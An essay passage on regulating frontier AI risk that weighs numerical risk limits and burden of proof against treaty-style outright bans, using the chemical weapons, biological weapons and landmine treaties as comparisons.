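The weakness of a risk limit is that the risk estimates are poor. If competent experts put the yearly risk from a project anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, a limit of 1 in 10,000 falls inside that range, and the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The project goes ahead if the regulator must show that the risk is too high, but stops if the developer must show that it is low enough. Koessler and colleagues thought that limits should inform decisions but not determine them while estimates remain so poor. That is prudent given the quality of the estimates, but it would leave a company free to proceed even when they are at their most alarming. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is closer to Vision Zero, under which an authority that leaves out a barrier has to explain why.

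The case for a pass-fail zero is strongest where a mistake cannot be undone and nobody can estimate its probability. Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which prohibit some risks as intolerable instead of managing them. Some AI companies have adopted a mild form of this approach by setting thresholds at which they say they will not release a model or will stop developing it.

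A rule that allows no chance of catastrophe would, if read literally, forbid every frontier model and probably much ordinary software, because nobody can prove that a probability is exactly zero. The landmine treaty avoids this problem by banning a kind of weapon, which an inspector can find in a warehouse. A workable ban for frontier AI would likewise have to name an act or a property that people can check, such as publishing the weights of a model that independent testers have found able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

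Such a ban also binds only those who accept it. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the landmine treaty, but it still protects people in the countries that have, because a mine that one army gives up cannot kill anyone. A ban on a dangerous kind of AI would protect people much less if even one capable developer refused it, because that developer's model could harm people in the countries that had signed.
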